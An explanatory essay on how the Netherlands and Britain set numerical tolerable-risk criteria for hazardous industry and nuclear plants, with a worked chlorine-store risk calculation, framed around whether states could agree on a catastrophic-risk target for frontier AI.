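# Numerical tolerable-risk criteria in different countries, and whether states could agree on one for frontier AI

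## What tolerable-risk numbers measure

Tolerable-risk criteria are numbers that governments use to decide how much risk of death a chemical plant, fuel store or nuclear reactor may impose on the people around it. Most set the maximum number of times in a million years that a death, or an accident of a given size, may happen. Governments use these numbers differently. The Dutch treat theirs as a legal limit, the British as the edge of a band within which operators must still reduce risk, and the Americans as a goal for reactors. These differences raise the question of whether states could agree on one number for frontier AI.

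Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A catastrophic-risk target for it would set a maximum probability of an AI-caused disaster of a specified size over a specified period. A hypothetical target might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a million people. A criterion for a chemical store has the same parts, and they are easier to see there.

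### One person's risk and the risk of many deaths

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), published by Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines risk as the probability that a specified event happens within a specified period or as the result of a specified situation. A risk figure is therefore incomplete unless it states the event and either the period or the situation.

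Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given hazard kills a particular person. *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook from TU Delft in the Netherlands, gives the formula as the probability of the accident multiplied by the probability of death if the accident happens. If a tank bursts once in 10,000 years and a burst kills one in ten people standing at a certain spot, the individual risk there is 1 in 100,000 per year, which engineers write as 10⁻⁵ per year.

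The formula doesn't specify whose risk it measures. A pensioner who is at home all day runs more risk from the tank next door than a commuter does, and planners can't design a housing estate around the daily movements of its future residents. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* gives this as the reason the Netherlands and Flanders moved to location-based individual risk, which is the risk to an imagined person who stays unprotected at one spot all year. Lager (2026), in *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessments of facilities handling hazardous substances*, written for Norway's civil protection directorate, adds that the imagined person does not flee or look for shelter, because the result should not rest on assumptions that could easily change. Analysts can therefore calculate the risk at any location, including an empty field, and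 join points of equal risk into contour lines on a map. The method somewhat overstates the risk to real residents, since someone who is away half the time bears roughly half the mapped risk.

Individual risk does not depend on how many people share it. TU Delft's example is a car with a technical fault that causes one death a year for every 100,000 cars. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the fault kills one person in a century. If it sells ten million, the fault kills 100 people a year, but the risk to each owner is the same.

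Deaths that come all at once raise a further problem, and for these regulators use societal risk: the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people at once. (The Dutch call it group risk.) Analysts draw it as an FN curve, with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom and the frequency, F, up the side. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so that each step along them multiplies by ten. An FN line is what the regulator draws on the same graph to mark how often accidents of each size may happen. Its usual formula is

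F(N) ≤ K / N^α

where K is the frequency that the regulator permits for accidents with one or more deaths, and α sets how fast the permitted frequency falls as deaths rise. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of −α. With a slope of −1, accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, which TU Delft calls risk neutral. With a slope of −2 they must be a hundred times rarer, which it calls risk averse.

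### Per year, per reactor, per hour

An annual risk figure suits a hazard that people are always exposed to. HSE, for example, puts the chance that lightning kills a given person in Britain at about 1 in ten million per year. Other hazards last only as long as an activity does, so HSE gives the risk of surgical anaesthesia per operation and the risk of travel per kilometre.

The choice of denominator can change the ranking of hazards, or at least the distance between them. In HSE's figures for Britain in the late 1980s, car travel killed 0.005 people per million kilometres and scheduled flights killed 0.0002, which makes flying 25 times safer per kilometre. At 800 kilometres an hour for the plane and 60 for the car, the same figures come to about 0.16 and 0.3 deaths per million hours, so flying is only about twice as safe per hour. The per-kilometre figures are useful for comparing ways to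 reach a destination, and the per-hour figures for comparing time spent in each vehicle.

Reactor safety measures accident frequency per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. If a serious accident has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the frequency across 100 similar reactors is 1 in 1,000 per year, and the chance of at least one such accident over 40 years is about 4 percent. HSE argued that because any plant in Britain's reactor programme could be the source of the accident, the risk that matters is that of the whole family of plants.

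Aviation standards express risk per flight hour. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on aircraft systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure is expected to occur over the working lives of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes an objective of less than one accident per ten million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, an equal share for each is one in a billion hours. The two figures therefore express the same standard, one for the whole aircraft and the other for a single failure condition. A person's yearly risk under this standard depends on how many hours they fly. If every accident killed everyone on board, a passenger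 who flies 20 hours a year would run a risk of 2 in a million per year from such accidents, and a pilot who flies 800 hours would run a risk of 80 in a million.

A number for frontier AI would also need to specify what it covers. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year would allow more total risk if it applied to each model than if it covered every model in the world together.

A criterion needs to specify the event as well as the period. Tolerable-risk criteria mostly count deaths and leave out injury, illness and ruined land. HSE gives the example of the 1976 dioxin release at Seveso in Italy, which is not known to have killed anyone but may have harmed the health of many. A plain count of deaths also ignores how many years of life each person loses. HSE estimates that a person who dies in an explosion loses about 35 years on average, while a person who dies of a radiation-induced cancer loses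 about 15. It suggests that an analyst could correct for this by giving the cancer death a weight of 15/35, or about 0.43.

### A risk assessment, step by step

A quantitative risk assessment (QRA) lists accident scenarios, assigns each a frequency and a consequence, and adds them up. For reactors, it is usually called a probabilistic safety assessment. The standard account for chemical sites is *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessment* (Uijt de Haag and Ale, 2005), a Dutch manual better known as the Purple Book. The manual is meant to produce assessments that other people can check, repeat and compare, so that results for two sites differ only because the sites differ.

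The analyst first selects the installations that contribute most to the risk, because a large site has too many to calculate them all. For each one, the analyst lists the ways it could lose its contents, such as a burst tank or a broken pipe, and gives each a yearly frequency, normally a standard value for that type of equipment. A toxic cloud does not harm a village upwind, so the analyst splits every release by weather class and wind direction, each with its own probability. For flammable gases, the analyst also splits releases by when and where the cloud ignites. The analyst then lays a grid over the map, with 25-metre cells near the site, and calculates the chance of death at each point for each combination. Multiplying the frequency of the release by the probabilities of the weather, wind, ignition and death gives one contribution to the individual risk at that point, and the sum of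 all the contributions is the individual risk.

Suppose a store holds chlorine on the edge of a small town. The frequencies in this example are invented. A pipe leak happens once in 5,000 years, and the wind blows towards the houses a tenth of the time, so accident A, a pipe leak that reaches the town, has a frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year. When the wind blows the other way, the gas drifts over empty fields and kills nobody. Accident B is a larger leak, with a frequency of 5 in a million per year, and accident C is the rupture of the biggest tank, at 5 in ten million per year. Both frequencies include the chance that the wind blows towards the town.

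To turn a cloud into a chance of death, Uijt de Haag and Ale use a probit function, a formula based on toxicity data. For chlorine it is

Pr = −6.35 + 0.5 × ln(c^2.75 × t)

where c is the concentration in milligrams per cubic metre and t is the time in minutes, capped at 30. A Pr of 3.72 means a 10 percent chance of death and a Pr of 5 means 50 percent. Half an hour in about 440 milligrams per cubic metre therefore kills one unprotected person in ten, and half an hour in about 1,100 kills one in two. Let those be the concentrations at the nearest house in accidents A and B. In accident C the gas there is so dense that death is practically certain.

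| Accident | Frequency per year | Chance of death at the nearest house | Individual risk at the house, per year | Deaths in all | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 2 in a million | 5 | 0.0001 |
| B | 5 in a million | 50% | 2.5 in a million | 20 | 0.0001 |
| C | 5 in ten million | 100% | 0.5 in a million | 200 | 0.0001 |
| All three | | | 5 in a million | | 0.0003 |

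The individual risk at the nearest house is 5 in a million per year, about fifty times HSE's figure for lightning. Lager recommends comparing such small numbers with the ordinary chance of dying, which in Norway is lowest among children aged five to ten, at about 1 in 10,000 per year. For a child of that age living in the house, the store would add 5 percent to the yearly chance of dying. For a man of 60, whose yearly chance HSE put at 1 in 65, it would add about 0.03 percent.

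Societal risk is calculated from the same three accidents by adding their frequencies, starting with the accident that kills the most people. Only C kills 200 or more, so the frequency of accidents with at least 200 deaths is 5 in ten million per year. B and C both kill 20 or more, which gives 5.5 in a million, or once in about 180,000 years. All three kill at least five, which gives 25.5 in a million. On a graph, these values make a staircase with one step for each accident. The death counts can't be calculated from the risk at the house, because societal risk concerns the people who actually live in the town, most of whom are indoors. By default, Uijt de Haag and Ale assume that people indoors are a tenth as likely to die from a toxic cloud as people outdoors.

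The last column of the table adds up to 0.0003 expected deaths per year, or one death in about 3,300 years. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, call this figure the potential loss of life. It is easy to grasp, but the Danish Environmental Protection Agency points out that many small accidents and a few large ones can produce the same total. In the store, each accident contributes exactly a third of the total.

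Suppose a second store can have only accident A, but has it three times as often, at 6 in 100,000 per year. Its expected deaths are also 0.0003 per year, and its individual risk at the nearest house is 6 in a million, slightly worse than the first store's. A regulator who looked only at the risk at the house would prefer the first store, even though an accident there can kill 200 people and one at the second can kill at most five. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues make the general point in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that a criterion for individual risk cannot by itself prevent accidents with many deaths from happening too often.

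The slope of an FN line affects whether the first store meets it. A line with slope −1 through the store's own value at five deaths permits accidents with 20 or more deaths at 6.4 in a million per year and accidents with 200 or more at 0.64 in a million, and the store stays below both limits. A line with slope −2 through the same point lowers those limits to 1.6 in a million and 0.016 in a million, which the store exceeds by factors of more than three and about thirty.

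### What a state does with the number

Suppose a state adopts 3 in a million per year as its figure for individual risk. The store's risk is 5 in a million, and what happens next depends on whether the figure is a limit, a target or a goal. If it is a limit, the operator has to cut the risk or lose the permit. If it is a target, the operator has to explain the excess, and the authority may still allow the store if moving it would cost too much or if the town needs the chlorine. If it is a goal, exceeding it does not by itself break the law. The authority might take the excess as a sign that its ordinary rules for chlorine tanks are too weak, and leave this store alone. Two states can therefore publish the same number and treat the same store differently.

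HSE also distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and expect it to come down further where it can. The store's neighbours might tolerate a risk of 5 in a million per year because the chlorine keeps their drinking water safe, and still press the owner for a stronger tank. HSE thought that the people who bear a risk should make the final judgement about whether to tolerate it, and that experts should give them the best technical advice available.

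## The Netherlands: a legal ceiling on each resident's risk

In the Netherlands, the chlorine store described above would not get a permit. It imposes a risk of 5 in a million per year on the nearest house, and Dutch law sets a limit of 1 in a million per year for homes. The authority would have to refuse even if the owner pointed out that the town needs the chlorine.

RIVM's *Nuchter omgaan met risico's* (2003), a review by the Dutch public health and environment institute, attributes this ceiling to the principle that every resident has an equal right to protection. A chemical plant benefits its customers, staff and shareholders, while most of the danger falls on the few people who live beside it. A government that compared only total benefits with total risks could nearly always justify a little more danger for those few. RIVM describes the common ceiling as a way to stop society from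 shifting risks onto particular groups, such as people who live near chemical works and airports.

Because the ceiling is law, residents can enforce it by showing that the calculated risk at their homes exceeds it. They don't have to prove that the owner is careless or that a safer tank is affordable. InfoMil's *Externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2005), the official handbook, states that the rules aim to guarantee citizens a minimum level of protection.

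### From dykes to filling stations

Floods were the first hazard for which the Dutch set an allowed frequency. Engineers had usually raised dykes to slightly above the level of the last flood. In the 1930s two civil servants, Van Veen and Wemelsfelder, analysed tide levels statistically and concluded that a higher dyke lowers the chance of a flood but never removes it. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, the government received warnings about weak dykes in the south-west in 1939 and again after the war, but the warnings had no effect. In 1953 a storm flood killed more than 1,800 people there.

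The Delta Committee, which the government set up after the flood, expressed its standards as the yearly frequency of the water level that a dyke must withstand. Jongejan (2008) explains in *How safe is safe enough?* that the committee justified these frequencies with a cost-benefit analysis, which sought to minimise the cost of the dykes plus the expected losses from later floods. The standard for Hoek van Holland, on the west coast, became 1 in 10,000 per year. The first Dutch safety numbers were therefore based on national costs and benefits rather than on a right held by each resident.

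That right came about through liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023) gives a participant's account. After the 1973 oil crisis, oil companies had to pay for gas that exporters used to burn off, so they looked for buyers. LPG became a popular motor fuel, and filling stations multiplied. In the same years, gas-cloud explosions killed 28 people at Flixborough in England and 14 at Beek in the Netherlands, and a road tanker explosion killed more than 200 at Los Alfaques in Spain.

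The first response, in 1978, was a table of distances. The chief environmental inspector allowed no homes within 25 metres of an LPG tank or filling point, at most two between 25 and 50 metres, eight between 50 and 100, and fifteen between 100 and 150.

A working committee then had to compare ways of landing and transporting LPG for the whole country. If safety decided between the alternatives, and one alternative was to do nothing, then doing nothing could always win. The committee could avoid that result only by accepting some remaining risk. Its chairman, Gruijters, asked whether the search for safer alternatives could stop somewhere. The answer was yes, provided the government set a general standard that did not depend on LPG. The memorandum that ministers sent to Parliament in February 1984 contained the first limit values for individual and societal risk.

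By then analysts could calculate such risks. A study of six installations in the Rijnmond, the port area west of Rotterdam, had shown that the calculations were feasible but slow and expensive, so the environment ministry took over developing a computer program, SAFETI, to do the repetitive work. The chemical companies in the study refused to contribute. According to Ale, they argued that they would not help build weapons for the "enemy".

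In 1989 the government extended the approach to radiation, toxic substances and major accidents in general in the policy paper *Premises for Risk Management*. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Not all risk are equal* (1995) credits the paper with moving risk to the centre of environmental policy. Ministers also hoped that a number agreed in Parliament would end most of the long legal battles between applicants and neighbours over individual permits.

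### Why one in a million

The number is usually justified by comparing it with the death rate of the people least likely to die. Jongejan notes that a risk of 1 in a million per year is roughly 1 percent of the death rate of the strongest age group, which is children. In Centraal Bureau voor de Statistiek's *Overlevingstafels naar leeftijd en geslacht 2002*, the national life table, boys between five and eleven died at rates of 0.7 to 1.7 in 10,000 per year, and 1 percent of that is 0.7 to 1.7 in a million. A ceiling set this way keeps a plant from raising even the safest nearby person's risk of death by more than about 1 percent. The proportional increase for an average person is much smaller. TU Delft calculates that lifelong exposure to this risk shortens life expectancy by about a day.

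There are other accounts of the number. Jongejan cites research that traces it to an American cancer study, where it served as a measure of "negligible" risk before spreading through US regulation and around the world. The safety engineer Trevor Kletz compared it with the risk from natural hazards such as lightning and floods. In 1972 the Dutch consultant Buschmann took a flood frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year for the dykes, multiplied it by a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the flood, and got 1 in ten million, which he considered negligible.

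These routes lead to different numbers, or to the same number by different reasoning, so none of them shows that 1 in a million is the correct ceiling. A government that accepted the argument about children could equally have chosen half a percent or two percent. The case for the Dutch limit depends more on everyone having the same ceiling than on its exact level.

*Premises* also set a lower level of 1 in 100 million per year, a hundredth of the maximum, below which the government would treat a risk as negligible. According to *Risk assessment in the Netherlands* (Beroggi, Abbas and colleagues, 1997), risks between the two levels had to come down to the negligible one. This was a severe demand. In the standard Dutch figures, a pressure vessel fails catastrophically once in a million years. To meet the lower level, a house would have to be far enough from the vessel that such a failure had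 at most a 1 in 100 chance of killing a person standing there.

The negligible level did not become part of the working rules. Gemeente Oude IJsselstreek's *Externe veiligheid notitie* (2009), a memo for a small municipality's council, lists the values the legislator had set: a limit value and a guide value for individual risk, and an orientation value for societal risk. The municipality could set its own ambitions within those. The aim of going below the ceiling remained as a general duty on companies, first to keep risks as low as reasonably achievable and later to use the best available techniques.

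### The 2004 decree

For twenty years the limit was policy without the force of law. About 800 LPG stations exceeded it, and Ale reports that the authorities fixed only 204 of them before the money ran out. Attention returned to the issue after a fireworks store exploded in Enschede in 2000 and killed 23 people. The decree on external safety (Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen) took effect in October 2004. Twynstra Gudde, a consultancy that reviewed the policy for the government, notes that authorities must follow the decree when they draw up zoning plans and when they grant permits. A plant therefore may not expand so far that its 1-in-a-million contour reaches houses, and a developer may not build houses inside the contour.

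The limit protects what the decree calls vulnerable objects: hospitals, schools, and houses at a density of more than two per hectare. The rule is less strict for less vulnerable objects, such as small offices. For those already standing near a plant, TU Delft gives the criterion as 1 in 100,000 per year, with the authority aiming for 1 in a million.

Societal risk has a different status. The Dutch line is

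F(N) ≤ 0.001 / N²

per site and per year, which makes it a risk-averse line with a slope of −2. Regulators developed it for LPG stations and later applied it to every site under the European rules on major accidents. For transport they use a line ten times higher, but per kilometre of route. The official definition of societal risk, in Staatsblad (2004), the government's law gazette, starts at ten deaths. The invented chlorine store compares with the line as follows.

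| Deaths | Guide, per year | Chlorine store, per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 10 in a million | 5.5 in a million | Below the guide |
| 20 or more | 2.5 in a million | 5.5 in a million | About twice the guide |
| 100 or more | 0.1 in a million | 0.5 in a million | Five times the guide |
| 200 or more | 0.025 in a million | 0.5 in a million | Twenty times the guide |

If the town cleared the nearest houses so that no resident's risk exceeded 1 in a million, and the rest of this table stayed the same, the authority could license the store despite the last three rows. It would have to take advice from the regional emergency services and then explain in public why it found the risk justified. TU Delft points out that an authority has to give its reasons even when the risk is below the line. *Evaluatie Verantwoordingsplicht Groepsrisico* (Ministerie van VROM, 2010), an evaluation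 for the environment ministry, traces this duty to account for societal risk to the fourth national environment plan.

Jongejan gives the best argument for not making this line a limit too. The ceiling on individual risk is about fairness, which calls for the same number everywhere. Societal risk is about whether a further reduction is worth its cost, and that differs from place to place. A town that can halve its risk by moving one tank should do more than a town that would have to rebuild its harbour, so a uniform legal limit would be too lax for the first and too strict for the second. Jongejan judges policy by its total costs and benefits, so someone who regards a disaster as worse than its death toll may not accept the argument. Another drawback of leaving societal risk to local judgement is that a municipality can approve a large office just outside the contour, adding hundreds of possible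 deaths to one accident, as long as it accounts for the decision.

### One program for every site

A legal limit on risk needs an agreed way to calculate that risk. If one consultant finds 0.8 in a million at a school and another finds 1.2, whether the school is legal depends on the choice of consultant. The Dutch already had a set of manuals known by the colours of their covers, ending with the Purple Book. RIVM's *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi* (2018) describes how the institute had several consultancies run the same calculations by the standard method to check whether they applied it in the same way.

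After 2004 the government prescribed both the software, a Dutch version of SAFETI called SAFETI-NL, and a manual for using it. According to RIVM's *Wat is een QRA* (2009), the manual's first version was approved in July 2007 and replaced the part of the Purple Book on industrial sites, describing the accident scenarios more explicitly. Together, the software and manual leave the analyst little freedom. The government also decided to change the software and its input values at most once every five years, because a town can't plan its housing around contours that move every year.

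### A ritual for permits

In April 2010 the Hazardous Substances Council, an official advisory body, criticised this system in unsolicited advice. Its title called the prescribed calculations a ritual for granting permits. The council accepted that the method was transparent and robust, but objected that the calculations had too little to do with safety and that the way the government organised them hindered new insights.

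The government answered point by point in February 2011, in a letter to Parliament, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu's *Veiligheidsregio's* (2011). It conceded that some failure frequencies were old, came partly from expert judgement and had no fully documented origin, and that the safety distances around LPG filling stations assumed that every road tanker had a pressure-relief valve, although no law required one. The method also gave buried LPG tanks a lower failure frequency than buried tanks of non-flammable gas, because the rule-makers had reasoned that fire can't make a buried tank burst by heating it. The ministry acknowledged that this was hard to justify by the actual causes of failure.

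The council and the ministry disagreed about whether the failure frequencies covered human error. An older manual added 5 in a million to the yearly failure frequency of a pressure vessel that lacked standard safety devices, which brought the total to 6 in a million. RIVM dropped the addition because it had been a penalty rather than an estimate, and required companies to fit the devices before doing any calculations. The council replied that corrosion, collisions and mistakes still happen once the devices are in place. The ministry answered that the standard frequency already included them. That answer is hard to check, given what the ministry had conceded about where the frequencies came from. The council also found that Dutch frequencies were about ten times lower than those used elsewhere, especially in Britain. The ministry preferred to compare the resulting safety distances, which it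 said were largely similar.

The main defence was that the council had mistaken the purpose of the calculation. It is used to decide how close plants and other buildings may be to each other, so it has to be uniform and stable. Other rules cover the safety of the plant itself. They require operators to use the best available techniques and run a safety management system, and authorities to keep permits up to date, whether or not this lowers the calculated risk. Where a site is unusual, the rules allow a documented departure from the standard method, and the authority can weigh local circumstances when it accounts for societal risk.

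I think this is a good answer for a planner but a weaker one for a resident. The limit is meant to give each resident a certain level of safety, but standard frequencies describe an average tank, so a badly maintained site can have the same contour as a well-maintained one. *Introduction of the concept of risk* describes an alternative, in which engineers first look for what can go wrong at the actual installation and then calculate the risk from what they find. This takes longer, but it shows where the owner could make the site safer. It would also bring back some of the analyst's freedom that the single program was meant to remove.

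New technology causes the same problem for the method. RIVM (2025) recorded that some participants at a March 2025 meeting that discussed hydrogen explosions considered standard models such as SAFETI-NL unsuitable for calculating the risk of detonation. RIVM replied that rules of thumb existed and better models were in development.

### What changed in 2024

In January 2024 the Environment and Planning Act (Omgevingswet) replaced the decree, as part of a merger of Dutch planning and environmental law. Parliament had agreed to the reform in 2016, and Ale blames the long delay on its complexity and the information systems it needed. The limit of 1 in a million for individual risk remains. The larger change is to societal risk, where the new rules introduce "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, which are mapped zones showing how far the effects of an accident could reach.

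One respondent to the public consultation on the draft rules, published on Internetconsultatie.nl, summed up the change as letting go of societal risk. The respondent saw the areas as an attempt to put the information in the FN graph, which administrators had found hard to use, on the planning map, and doubted that authorities could foresee what the areas would mean for safety and building. For toxic clouds, the draft gave a fixed distance only along the national transport routes, and every other case would need its own calculation.

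Those comments concern a draft, so they are better evidence of the policy's direction than of its final wording. Municipalities still have to consider the danger to groups of people inside the attention areas. But the line of 0.001 divided by N², the most explicit Dutch statement of how rare a disaster of a given size should be, is no longer central. An attention area shows that an accident could reach a neighbourhood, but not how often that would happen.

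### Other hazards, other ceilings

The promise of equal protection applies to each hazard separately, and the limits differ. Since 2017, the flood standard has allowed a yearly chance of death of at most 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit for chemical plants. STOWA, the research foundation of the Dutch water authorities, describes this as basic safety for everyone behind a primary flood defence. Dykes must be stronger where a flood could kill large groups or cause great economic damage.

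TU Delft justifies the difference by starting from a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, about what young men run in traffic, and multiplying it by a policy factor that falls as exposure becomes less voluntary and less beneficial to the person exposed. People who live in the delta do not choose the flood risk, but they gain something from living there, so the factor is 0.1. The neighbours of an LPG station gain nothing from it, so the factor is 0.01. If a flood kills one in ten of the people in its path, the flood ceiling of 1 in 100,000 per year means that the defences may fail at most once in 10,000 years.

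For radiation, the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Principles of radiation protection* (1994) reports a ceiling on yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 for all sources together and, derived from it, 1 in a million for a single source, such as a reactor. This is strict by international standards. The International Commission on Radiological Protection limits the public's dose from all regulated activities to 1 millisievert per year. The commission estimates a fatal cancer risk of about 5 percent per sievert, so its limit corresponds to a yearly risk of about 5 in 100,000, five times the Dutch total. However, the commission intends its limit as an upper bound, from which authorities derive lower values for each source.

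Airports are the hardest case for the Dutch position, because their neighbours don't choose the risk either. RIVM counted at least 37,000 residents with a risk above 1 in a million in 2003, of whom 19,000 lived near airports and 14,000 near LPG stations. The government planned to bring the LPG stations below the limit by 2010. For airports it raised the limit to 1 in 100,000 instead, because equal protection for people living nearby would have cost too much. RIVM recommended that the government make such choices openly and always start from 1 in a million. Where that proved very expensive, politicians could look for cheaper measures or accept a higher risk for that kind of hazard.

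## Britain: bands of tolerability and a duty to keep reducing risk

The chlorine store that Dutch law would refuse could stay open in Britain. British regulators treat a risk to the public of 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable, and the risk at the house nearest the store is a twentieth of that, 5 in a million per year. But the owner would still have to take every reasonable safety measure and show that none remains. This duty to keep reducing risk comes first, and regulators use the numbers mainly to decide how hard to press owners for further reductions.

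The argument for this approach builds on HSE's distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it. If people tolerate a risk only for its benefits, and only while someone keeps reducing it, a number alone cannot show that the risk is tolerable. The store's risk of 5 in a million might be reasonable if the tanks are as safe as anyone can sensibly make them, but unreasonable if a cheap valve would halve it. HSE adds that people can view two hazards with identical risks differently, since they dread some hazards more than others and have more choice about some.

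A fixed ceiling also gives an owner no reason to reduce risk below it. If the store's risk were 0.9 in a million, it would pass the Dutch limit, and only other rules could press the owner to reduce the risk further. Under the British duty, the owner would have to fit the cheap valve at 0.9 in a million as well as at 5.

### From a mine roadway to a reactor inquiry

Britain's duty to keep reducing risk is older than its numerical criteria. In 1949 the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner killed when the unsupported side of an underground road fell on him. The law excused a mine owner who could show that it was not reasonably practicable to make the road secure. The Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines, argued that propping up all its roads would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically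 possible". Before any accident happens, an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner is excused only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The Board had not shown this, so it lost.

Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which applies to every employer in Great Britain. Employers must protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and an employer on trial has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Regulators usually call this standard ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

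Britain's tolerable-risk numbers came out of the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, reported in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He asked HSE to publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, and wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE later recalled that this attitude was new. Many experts had thought risk figures too uncertain and difficult for most people, and some had said openly that a public discussion would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone.

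HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in February 1988, invited comments and printed all of them that November. It issued a revised version in 1992, after Michael Barnes examined the document at his inquiry into a new reactor at Hinkley Point. In 2001 *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to every industry HSE regulated. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) points out that the duty to reduce risk is law, but the numbers are only the regulators' policy.

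### Three bands

The numbers divide risk into three bands.

| Band | Yearly risk of death, public | Yearly risk of death, workers | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | Refuses the activity unless the risk comes down, apart from exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Allows it only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
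| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Does not normally press for more |

The legal duty to reduce risk applies in all three bands. An owner whose risk is below 1 in a million still has to take any reasonable measure to reduce it, although an inspector is unlikely to ask about this.

According to HSE, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was typical of the most dangerous jobs in industries such as mining, 1 in 10,000 was the general risk of dying in a traffic accident, and 1 in a million was the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. The upper boundary for the public, 1 in 10,000, therefore allows a factory to be about as dangerous to a neighbour as traffic is. That is a hundred times the Dutch limit, and HSE itself observed that people demand very low levels for risks that others impose on them.

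The British reply is that the boundary marks where a regulator would normally refuse an activity, and that a site just below it has to do the most to improve. In 1992 HSE also adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 per year for new nuclear stations. The reply depends on inspectors pressing owners to reduce risk to well below the boundary. A resident facing a risk of 5 in 100,000 per year can't rely on the number alone in court, as a Dutch resident could, and has to argue that a particular measure is reasonable.

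For accidents that kill many people at once, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets a single point instead of a line. HSE proposed to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency at a major industrial site exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. It took this level from studies of the refineries and gas stores at Canvey Island, on the Thames estuary. The invented chlorine store meets the criterion, because its only accident with 50 or more deaths has a frequency of 5 in ten million per year, which is 1/400 of the limit. The criterion applies to each site separately, so if a hundred sites all ran exactly at the limit, Britain could expect such an accident about once in fifty years.

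### Paired levels for nuclear sites

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which was part of HSE until 2014, turned the bands into pairs of numbers for its inspectors. The Basic Safety Level separates unacceptable risk from tolerable, and the Basic Safety Objective separates tolerable from broadly acceptable. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps the name Basic Safety Level but renames the Basic Safety Objective the Regulatory Focus Level. The main levels for accidents are as follows.

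| Yearly frequency of | Basic Safety Level | Lower level (Objective, now Focus Level) |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Accidents that give someone off the site 100 to 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Accidents that give someone off the site more than 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

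The criterion in the last row covers all accidents at a site and includes eventual deaths as well as immediate ones, such as a death from cancer thirty years after a release. It is much stricter than the criterion for ordinary industry, because a reactor accident with twice as many deaths has to be twenty times rarer, even before the duty to reduce risk applies.

ONR recognises that older plants may not meet modern Basic Safety Levels. A plant that exceeds one may keep operating only if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term, and has a plan to reduce it as soon as possible. Otherwise inspectors consider shutting the plant or restricting what it does. The framework has no legal status, and operators may use other measures, such as core damage frequency, the calculated yearly frequency of an accident that badly damages the reactor core.

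ONR also tells inspectors not to let operators hide a dangerous period in a yearly average. Suppose a one-day repair carries a risk that would amount to 1 in 1,000 if it lasted all year. That day adds less than 3 in a million to the yearly risk, but ONR does not accept the low figure as sufficient. The operator also has to show that it has suitable precautions for the day itself, including a way to reverse the work or regain control if something goes wrong.

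### Pricing a safety measure

In the middle band, what an owner must do depends on what "reasonably practicable" means. Usually nobody does a calculation to decide this. Inspectors first ask whether the owner follows relevant good practice, meaning the established standards for that kind of hazard. If other chlorine stores normally have automatic shut-off valves, the owner will find it hard to justify not having them. A cost calculation becomes useful for measures that go beyond good practice.

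Suppose the owner of the chlorine store could install a system that halves the frequency of all three accidents. Expected deaths would fall from 0.0003 per year to 0.00015. Over 25 years, the system would save

0.00015 × 25 = 0.00375 deaths

which is one death for every 267 stores that install it.

To compare this with the cost, the owner needs a price for preventing a death. British departments use an official value that economists estimate from what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. Fingleton gives an idea of its size in a complaint about bats. The builders of a high-speed railway spent £100 million on a tunnel to shield about 300 of them, or roughly £330,000 each, which Fingleton equates with a sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life. That puts the human value at about £2 million. The benefit of the system is then

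0.00375 × £2 million = £7,500

If the test were simple proportion, the owner could refuse any system that cost more than £7,500. With a gross-disproportion factor of ten, the owner could refuse only a system that cost more than £75,000.

The law does not set the factor. According to Fingleton, the nuclear industry uses ten at the Basic Safety Level and one at the Basic Safety Objective. At the Sizewell inquiry, HSE suggested about two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. The store's risk of 5 in a million is close to the bottom of the tolerable band, so a factor of two would be easier to defend than ten. That would lower the threshold to £15,000, so the owner could refuse the £50,000 system.

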